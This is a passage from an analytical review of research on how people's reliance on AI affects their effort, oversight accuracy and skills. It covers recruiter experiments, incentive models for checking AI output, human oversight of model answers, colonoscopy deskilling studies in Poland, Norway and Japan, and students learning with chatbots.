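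To find out which departures from the score are mistakes, researchers need an outcome that matters to both the county and its screeners. A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, came closer to this by measuring injuries. Grimon and Mills let child protection workers see a similar score for some reports but not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see the score. The pattern suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other important details of the allegation.

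## Recruiters who worked less carefully with a better AI

Testing whether a better AI makes people less careful requires comparing people who use AIs of different quality, rather than people with and without an AI. Dell’Acqua did this with professional recruiters in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent far less time on each job application than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and made no better decisions.

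Those two AIs were accurate only on average, but another group had an AI that was right in every case. That group's results are just as informative.

### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. They had an hour to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

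Hiring decisions rarely have a known correct answer, so Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, and told the recruiters to judge mathematical ability alone. The correct decision was to interview applicants whose test scores were above a set threshold and turn down those below it. Recruiters clicked to open each part of an application, so the software recorded how much they looked at and for how long.

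One group worked without AI. The "perfect" AI looked up the answer. The "good" and "bad" AIs were conventional prediction algorithms from an earlier experiment with about 400 software engineers. The "good" AI was the best algorithm from that experiment, and the "bad" AI combined two middling ones.

Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They then assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each one whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the remaining 32 applications, which counted towards the results. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

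### Accuracy, time and effort

The figures below add Dell’Acqua's estimate of each AI's effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | Bad AI (75%) | Good AI (85%) | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

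Recruiters with the bad AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the good AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions depends on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a scale from 1 to 10. On that scale, the bad-AI group scored about 7.4 and the good-AI group about 7.2, a borderline statistically significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

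Retellings have made the result sound firmer than it is. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The recruiters with high-quality AI actually did about 2 points better, though that difference could also be due to chance.

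The difference in time is much more convincing. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good one. But the good-AI group took almost as long as the group with no AI and opened just as much of each application. It is therefore at least as accurate to say that the bad AI made recruiters work harder as that the good AI made them less careful.

Spending less time doesn't always mean taking less care. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for checking cases that a court may decide against a defendant who hasn't responded. People using it took over 25% less time on each requirement and were about 5 percentage points more accurate.

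The recruiters did not become less accurate as the hour went on. Those with the good AI were about 2 points ahead of the no-AI group in both halves of the scored applications, and those with the bad AI were about 3 points ahead. The experiment therefore shows people putting in less effort from early on, not the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge described in operators watching a machine. An hour may be too short for such a decline to appear.

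Collins also doubts that accuracy caused the difference, because the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so they may have reacted to the wording. They can't have learned much about the difference from practice, since in eight applications the good AI would make about one mistake and the bad AI about two. If the wording was responsible, an employer might keep people alert by describing a good AI more cautiously, without making it less accurate.

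### A model of when people stop checking

Dell’Acqua explains the trade-off with a model in which a worker decides, case by case, whether checking is worth the effort. The AI gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and higher signals are more common for good candidates. From the signal, the worker works out the probability *P* that this candidate is good enough:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

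Here *p* is the share of candidates who are good enough, and *a* is the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the signal is pure noise, and as *a* grows the signal approaches certainty.

A worker who decides on this basis is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Checking always gives the right answer but takes effort C, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. The worker therefore checks only when P is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the worker checks when P is between 10% and 90%.

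A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the worker checks less often. Each unchecked decision is safer than before, but there are more of them. If half the candidates are good enough and C is 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| AI's own accuracy | Share of candidates the worker checks | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
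| 95% | 16% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 3% | 99.8% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% makes the final decisions slightly worse. Further improvement makes them better again, because the AI leaves so few errors to catch.

The worker has not made a mistake in this model, because moving from the 75% AI to the 85% AI saves effort worth about 0.03 per candidate and loses accuracy worth about 0.006. But an employer who has already paid for the worker's hour gains nothing from the saved effort and still has to deal with the extra errors.

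In the model, checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and argues that the same tension would remain if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing a right answer. But recruiters working alone were right only 72.3% of the time. When a person's judgement is less reliable than the AI, persuading them to rely on their own judgement more can make decisions worse.

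### Whether the AI should have worked alone

Recruiters who used the good AI made the correct decision 74% of the time, but they would have reached 85% by accepting all its recommendations. Recruiters who used the bad AI scored about the same as it would have alone. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

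The data support him on this task. No group did better than the good AI alone, and even recruiters with the perfect AI only matched it. Recruiters overrode the good AI about 26% of the time, although it was wrong only 15% of the time. They therefore rejected correct advice in at least 11% of their decisions, even if they caught every mistake.

The perfect AI gives the clearest example of failure with accurate outputs. Recruiters were told it was more than 99% accurate, and it was right every time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations. They had no reason to think they could do better. This is under-reliance, the opposite of paying too little attention and deferring to the AI. It seems to have been more common among recruiters who called themselves experienced. The perfect AI raised their accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 for the others.

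*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes similar evidence from a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

Dell'Acqua suggests that employers might still want a person involved because, for example, applicants tailor their CVs to get past screening software and workers may know things that the AI doesn't. The experiment couldn't test either reason well, because its applications came from survey data and the recruiters had to judge applicants only on mathematics. The case for removing people is weaker where they have contextual information, as the child welfare screeners did.

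### Paying people to look for rare errors

If a person does stay involved, the employer needs them to inspect the AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this inspection becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

In the simplest model, a worker spends time and effort worth *c* to check one output, errors occur at rate *e*, and the worker earns *r* for catching one. Checking is worthwhile only if *e* × *r* is greater than *c*, so the reward must be more than 10*c* when the error rate is 10% and more than 100*c* when it is 1%.

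If checking an output costs the worker $1 and one output in a hundred is wrong, a $100 reward for catching an error costs the employer an average of about $1 per output. The employer pays far more if it sees only whether the final answer is right and pays for that. A correct answer then has to earn the worker about $100 every time to make checking worthwhile, even though the AI would have got 99 out of 100 right anyway.

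*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves this more generally. If workers earn a fixed amount per correct answer, the payment needed to keep them checking grows at least in proportion to 1/e. The payment may grow more slowly under more elaborate schemes based only on the accuracy of the final answers, but it still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational employer might respond by limiting the use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Relying on the AI alone can be sensible. If an uncaught error costs the employer $50 and a check costs $1, checking isn't worth paying for once the error rate falls below 2%. The paradox matters most where a rare error would be very costly.

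In these models, workers weigh only pay against effort. The models leave out professional pride and fear of blame, which may keep some people checking the AI's output even when the pay doesn't justify the effort.

People check the AI's work less carefully because it is usually right, and the harm comes when they miss the errors it still makes. As with the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, the bad decision taken alone counts as model error, but that label leaves out the habit of not checking that led to it. Making errors rarer would reduce the number that people miss, but would also give them even less reason to look for the rest.

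### How an unchanged average can hide the damage

Finding this damage requires separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. Dell'Acqua's results don't separate them, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) does. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Sampura Research led the work, with contributors from several institutions including Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

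Many of the questions involved overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other questions tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer, so the percentages below describe groups of three.

The study tested two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash Preview divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

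| | Correct overall | Correct on questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With the model's help, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they correctly answered far fewer of the questions it had gotten wrong. Their accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. These gains offset the losses, so an evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would not have shown the change. For someone overseeing an AI, the questions it gets wrong matter most. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, people were right 89.7% of the time when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

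People often missed the right answer even when the AI had listed it. On the deception questions, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the correct one. People couldn't see the ranking, yet only 11% of those who chose a listed answer in these cases picked the correct one. Gemini often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

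The 20.6% figure only approximates the share of bad advice that people caught, because Shi and colleagues identified the model's errors from its answers when tested alone, and the advice people saw could be different. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the internet when tested alone but not when helping people. On one of these sets, people did 26.3 points worse with Sonnet's suggestions than without them, and some of that loss may be because the advice was worse than the answers the model gave alone.

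The researchers also collected data for the conditions in separate rounds and have no record of randomly assigning people to conditions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The study also doesn't show that high accuracy caused the lapse. The researchers chose tasks because they were hard for models, and Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, little better than people. The study shows that people helped by an AI can repeat its mistakes even when it is wrong about a third of the time. It can't show whether the problem would grow with a better model, which Dell'Acqua's experiment was designed to test.

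### Making people think before they see the answer

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or to delay its recommendation. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), it reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did.

However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the 2021 experiment, they mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking may gain the least.

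The measures don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This fits the incentive model, in which making checking easier has the same effect as raising the reward.

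Forcing people to rely more on themselves can also reduce accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters already rejected too much correct advice, and making them more independent could have lowered their scores further. The kidney specialists who gave their own diagnosis first also left more than half of GPT-5's useful corrections unused. Trials of such measures should therefore count the correct advice people reject as well as the errors they catch.

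Another option is to show people the evidence the AI found without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. They tested neither this nor asking people to answer first, but suggest trying both on cases where the model is confidently wrong.

Employers could also stop asking people to check everything. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring recommends that other workplaces follow the advice from the chest X-ray study by automating decisions where the AI is confident and saving people's attention for harder cases. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In Shi's study, Sonnet's stated confidence predicted its errors only moderately well, with an AUC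 of 0.73. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best rule for choosing between the person and the model in each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Also, if confident decisions were automated, nobody would review the ones the AI got wrong.

Yin and colleagues propose that employers make the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of tasks where the right answer is already known, and pay workers a bonus for each of these planted errors they correct. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus above 20c makes checking worthwhile however rarely the AI errs by itself. The employer has to prepare errors that workers can't recognise without checking, pay the bonuses, and use workers' time on tasks whose answers it already has. The researchers tested the scheme in simulations that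 assumed workers would respond to the bonus as the theory predicts, so its effect on real people is unknown.

Even experts miss many planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments. A bonus can motivate people to check the AI's work, but it won't help them catch errors they can't recognise.

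## Endoscopists working without AI after months of using it

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had AI available throughout, but doctors sometimes have to work without it. Their unaided performance can show whether using AI has weakened a skill they already had. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Researchers in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026 gave doctors a similar tool, took it away and found no significant change.

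### How the software helps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

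Polyp-detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining that may or may not be an adenoma. Some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether the box marks a real polyp. The software can't detect polyps in parts of the bowel that the camera doesn't show.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI software and 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice have been less consistent, and Zhou's own unit at Stanford stopped using the software after a three-month trial showed no benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports more favourable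 results from the largest test so far, in which US veterans' hospitals were chosen at random to receive the devices. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, and detection rose whatever the endoscopist's skill, according to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

The software therefore seems accurate enough to help on average, though neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study checked each box it drew. Its accuracy matters less here than in the earlier cases, because when an endoscopist misses an adenoma with the software off, the miss can't be a software error.

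### The drop in Poland

The four Polish clinics introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, whether they used it depended on the examination date. Budzyń and colleagues later used records from September 2021 to March 2022 to compare unaided examinations from the roughly three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to allow time for the endoscopists to get used to the software.

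The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

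Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas, which are large or look more likely to become cancer, per examination before they used AI and 0.063 after. There was no sign that they missed more of these, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study can't exclude a change of nearly half in either direction.

The drop also varied across clinics and endoscopists. At the two clinics with the highest initial rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, the rate fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points. The published counts imply falls of about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but account for about two thirds of the shortfall.

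Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at the two leading clinics could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it would explain the overall drop only if the whole group had happened to do unusually well that autumn.

The overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0089), but the evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests. The statistical model allowed each endoscopist a different starting rate but estimated one change for all of them. If AI affects some endoscopists much more than others, the published interval understates how uncertain it is to generalize from these 19 endoscopists to others.

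### Patients, season and workload

No group of endoscopists went through the same months without getting the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate.

The share of men among the patients rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the change in patients makes the drop in detection more striking, citing the larger share of men and a rise in the use of sedation. They don't mention age in this argument, and sedation made no detectable difference in their data.

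Neither change looks large enough to matter much. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to produce a six-point drop, the share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points, and a three-year change in median age doesn't suggest a shift that large. The adjusted odds ratio, 0.69, is also almost identical to the unadjusted one, 0.70.

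Unrecorded differences between the earlier and later patients are harder to rule out. The records gave no reason for the examination for 37% of the patients. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have differed from the autumn patients in more than age and sex. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

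Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, puts workload first among the rival explanations he gives in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. However, these figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Screening examinations had stopped, so the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less.

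The results with the software on give some support to these rival explanations. Detection was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% for the same endoscopists before they had any software. The doctor and the AI together did no better than the doctor had alone a few months before, and possibly worse (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). If the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were busier, detection would have fallen on every day, and the software would have made up part of the loss on the days it was on. But the same pattern would appear if the doctors had become less watchful on every day.

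Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these numbers that trials of the software may exaggerate its benefit. Most trials compare examinations that use the software with unaided ones, and the endoscopists doing the unaided ones may have got worse at working without AI after using it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had already used the software.

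### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI did cause the drop, Osmani asks whether doctors with more than 27 years' experience could really lose a skill in three months, or whether they had changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the software was off.

The endoscopists' limited exposure to the software makes it harder to believe that they lost skill. They averaged about 39 examinations each with it on (734 in total), not counting those left out of the analysis. They also still practised regularly without it, because it was off for almost half of the later examinations. This sets them apart from the operators in Bainbridge's account, who lose a manual skill because they no longer use it, and weakens the similar comparison with pilots that Budzyń and colleagues make in their reply to critics.

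Reduced effort fits the timing better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the software was running. Endoscopists who have learned to wait for the software's box may keep searching less when the software is off. This is a guess, though, because the experiment measured people while they had the software.

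The study lacks data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the tube, which would have been the most helpful measurement. Shorter inspections on days without AI would have suggested that they were making less effort. The endoscopists also inevitably knew whether the software was on, and some may have treated the days without it as less important.

A third possibility is that the endoscopists shifted their attention to other tasks. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths need treatment. They compare this with calculators and autopilot, and consider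 it harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data show no gain to offset the loss. Better exposure of the bowel should have helped endoscopists find adenomas with or without the software.

In another letter in the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov say the true drop may have been larger. The detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which are also linked to later bowel cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues agree that the effect could be stronger for these lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort, but they have no data to test this.

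In the same reply, they describe their study as generating hypotheses rather than reaching definitive conclusions. Some coverage has been less careful. The subheading of *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites studies and says that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians".

### Taking the software away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

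The trial measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, judging the size by eye against an instrument. It used this measure instead of the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national registry uses the same measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

| | Before | With the software | After removal | Odds ratio, after versus before |
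|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (3,208 examinations) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (1,805 examinations) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The software helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced endoscopists were significantly better or worse than before. Three of the experienced endoscopists had lower rates at the end than at the start, and three had higher rates.

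The result for the less experienced group is less reliable than the other group's. Three of its seven endoscopists did only 14 to 25 examinations each after the software was removed, so nearly all of the group's final figure comes from the other four. The group's patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make finding polyps of this size more likely. The published odds ratios for this comparison adjust for differences between endoscopists but not between patients, and adjusting for both would probably have lowered the 1.03.

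These endoscopists were also still learning. The final phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss caused by the software. How training with the software from the start affects beginners is a separate question, which *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) calls the priority for research.

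The main doubt about the experienced group is whether they relied on the software at all, since it didn't raise their detection rate even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Some found the sound especially disturbing, and false alarms could be tiring. A doctor who largely ignores the boxes has little reason to search less carefully, so their detection rate is unlikely to fall much without them.

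### How far the two studies disagree

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, with one study on each side, but the two results are closer than that suggests. The Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The lower end of the Norwegian interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. A rough test of the difference between the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could account for the difference.

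The Norwegian trial had more data on experienced endoscopists, with over 1,000 examinations in each phase. Pedersen and colleagues planned its size to detect a five-point improvement while the software was in use. If we ignore that each endoscopist did many of the examinations, the trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall in the experienced group after the software was removed, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. For the less experienced group, its chance of detecting even a six-point fall was only about 60%.

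The measures also differ, and the Norwegian one could miss a real decline because it excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, where the software helps most. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm from 5.8% to 10.6%. If endoscopists come to depend on the software, they probably do so most for the growths that are easiest to overlook, so they could get worse at finding tiny adenomas without any change in the Norwegian figures. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland is also consistent with this.

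A decline confined to tiny adenomas would be less serious for patients, since very few of them become cancer. It would still be a warning, because a doctor who finds fewer small adenomas may be looking less carefully in general. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the adenoma detection rate probably predicts later cancers because it reflects how thoroughly the endoscopist inspects the bowel.

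Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish study measured unaided work during months when the endoscopists were also using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian trial measured it after the software had been removed. They suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and wear off once people stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill. If so, the Norwegian trial may have measured too late, or averaged over too long a period, to detect a short dip. It reports the last phase as a whole, and a dip in the first 20 or 30 examinations after removal could disappear in an average of 100 or more.

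The Norwegian trial shares the Polish study's basic weakness because it is also a before-and-after comparison with no control group. But it is better evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill than the Polish study is for one, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the endoscopists after they stopped using the software.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), resembles the Polish one more closely because its endoscopists alternated between working with the software and without it. A Japanese hospital had the software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The researchers compared 2,356 examinations with the software and 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar. Detection in the rooms without the software did not decline over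 the three years. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was installed continued to improve when working without it, and the others stayed about the same.

This is evidence against a steady erosion of skill, but three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring, while noting that the research team included developers of the software. (The editorial also says that the Polish drop was largest among less experienced endoscopists. The Polish study included only experienced ones.)

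Henry and East noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the examinations without the software and 0.7% of those with it. They suggest that the software's boxes may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference. The group thinks it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching didn't account for. If so, those differences also make the comparison weaker evidence that the endoscopists' skills held up.

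### Days without AI as a remedy

Several of the critics recommend that endoscopists regularly spend periods working with the software switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule these periods for everyone, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want them for trainees. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, gives a practical reason for keeping the skill: a cyber-attack or IT failure could make the software unavailable without warning.

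But the Polish endoscopists already had regular days without AI, and their detection rate fell on those days. If the software caused the fall, unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal such a fall. Endoscopists might also try harder without AI if they knew that someone was looking at their unaided results.

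Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials in which endoscopists would work with and without AI in random order. A trial would also need endoscopists who never get the software, to separate its effect from changes in season or patients. Dominitz and colleagues had 97 comparison hospitals without the devices, so a large trial of this kind is feasible. Researchers could also record inspection times and count adenomas of every size from the first day after the software is switched off, which would help show whether any fall in detection came from reduced effort and how long it lasted.

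## Students and programmers who learn less with correct answers at hand

The Polish endoscopists already had a skill to lose, but a beginner who has an AI do the exercises may never acquire one, even if the AI does them all correctly.

Researchers can detect this failure only by testing people without the AI. They also need a comparison group, because beginners have no earlier level of skill that could decline.

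### Fractions with the solutions supplied

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of correct help. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, either alone or with a chat assistant beside the problem. After roughly ten minutes the assistant disappeared, and everyone had three more problems to solve without help. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

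The assistant ran on GPT-5, and the researchers gave it the solutions to the fraction problems in advance. Wrong answers therefore can't explain much of the results. One of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem, so people who had the assistant could have read the full solution a few minutes earlier.

In the first experiment, with 354 people, those who had used the AI solved fewer test problems than the control group and skipped more. But only the AI users lost their help when the test began, and the sudden change might have put them off. In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it for the test too. They also had everyone first try three problems without help. Among the 283 people who got all three right, those who then used the AI solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 85% for the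 control group (p = 0.03). The AI users also skipped slightly more problems (7% against 5%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Each showed two short texts that disagreed and asked how one author would respond to the other.

| Reading test, after the AI was gone | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| People who had practised with GPT-5 | 76% | 8% |
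| People who had practised alone | 89% | 1% |

Giving up could account for about half of the 13-point gap in this test, since a skipped question can't be solved. It is also slightly less certain that the help was correct here, because GPT-5 worked from the texts and answer options rather than from a prepared solution.

In the second experiment, Grace Liu and colleagues found that people who asked the assistant directly for answers did worse on the test than every other group, and worse than they had done at the start. Those who asked for hints did not show the same decline. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task to begin with. The study can't rule this out, because the opening problems measured people's skill but not their willingness to keep trying.

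Adults who can multiply fractions don't forget how in ten minutes, so it isn't obvious what the AI users had lost. The researchers suggest that an assistant that finishes a problem in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both explanations concern persistence more than knowledge. A less worrying possibility is that participants saw little reason to work hard once the tool was gone, because they were paid a flat fee.

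The experiments are therefore good evidence that correct help can reduce the effort people make right afterwards, but weaker evidence that it would stop a child from learning fractions, because few participants were learning anything new. Grace Liu and colleagues still worry about children, since a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra.

### A school experiment with a less accurate chatbot

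The best-known experiment on learning with AI did involve students who were studying the material. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) worked with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran over four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms across three grades.

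One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had input from teachers and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Afterwards, all the students took a test without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
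|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

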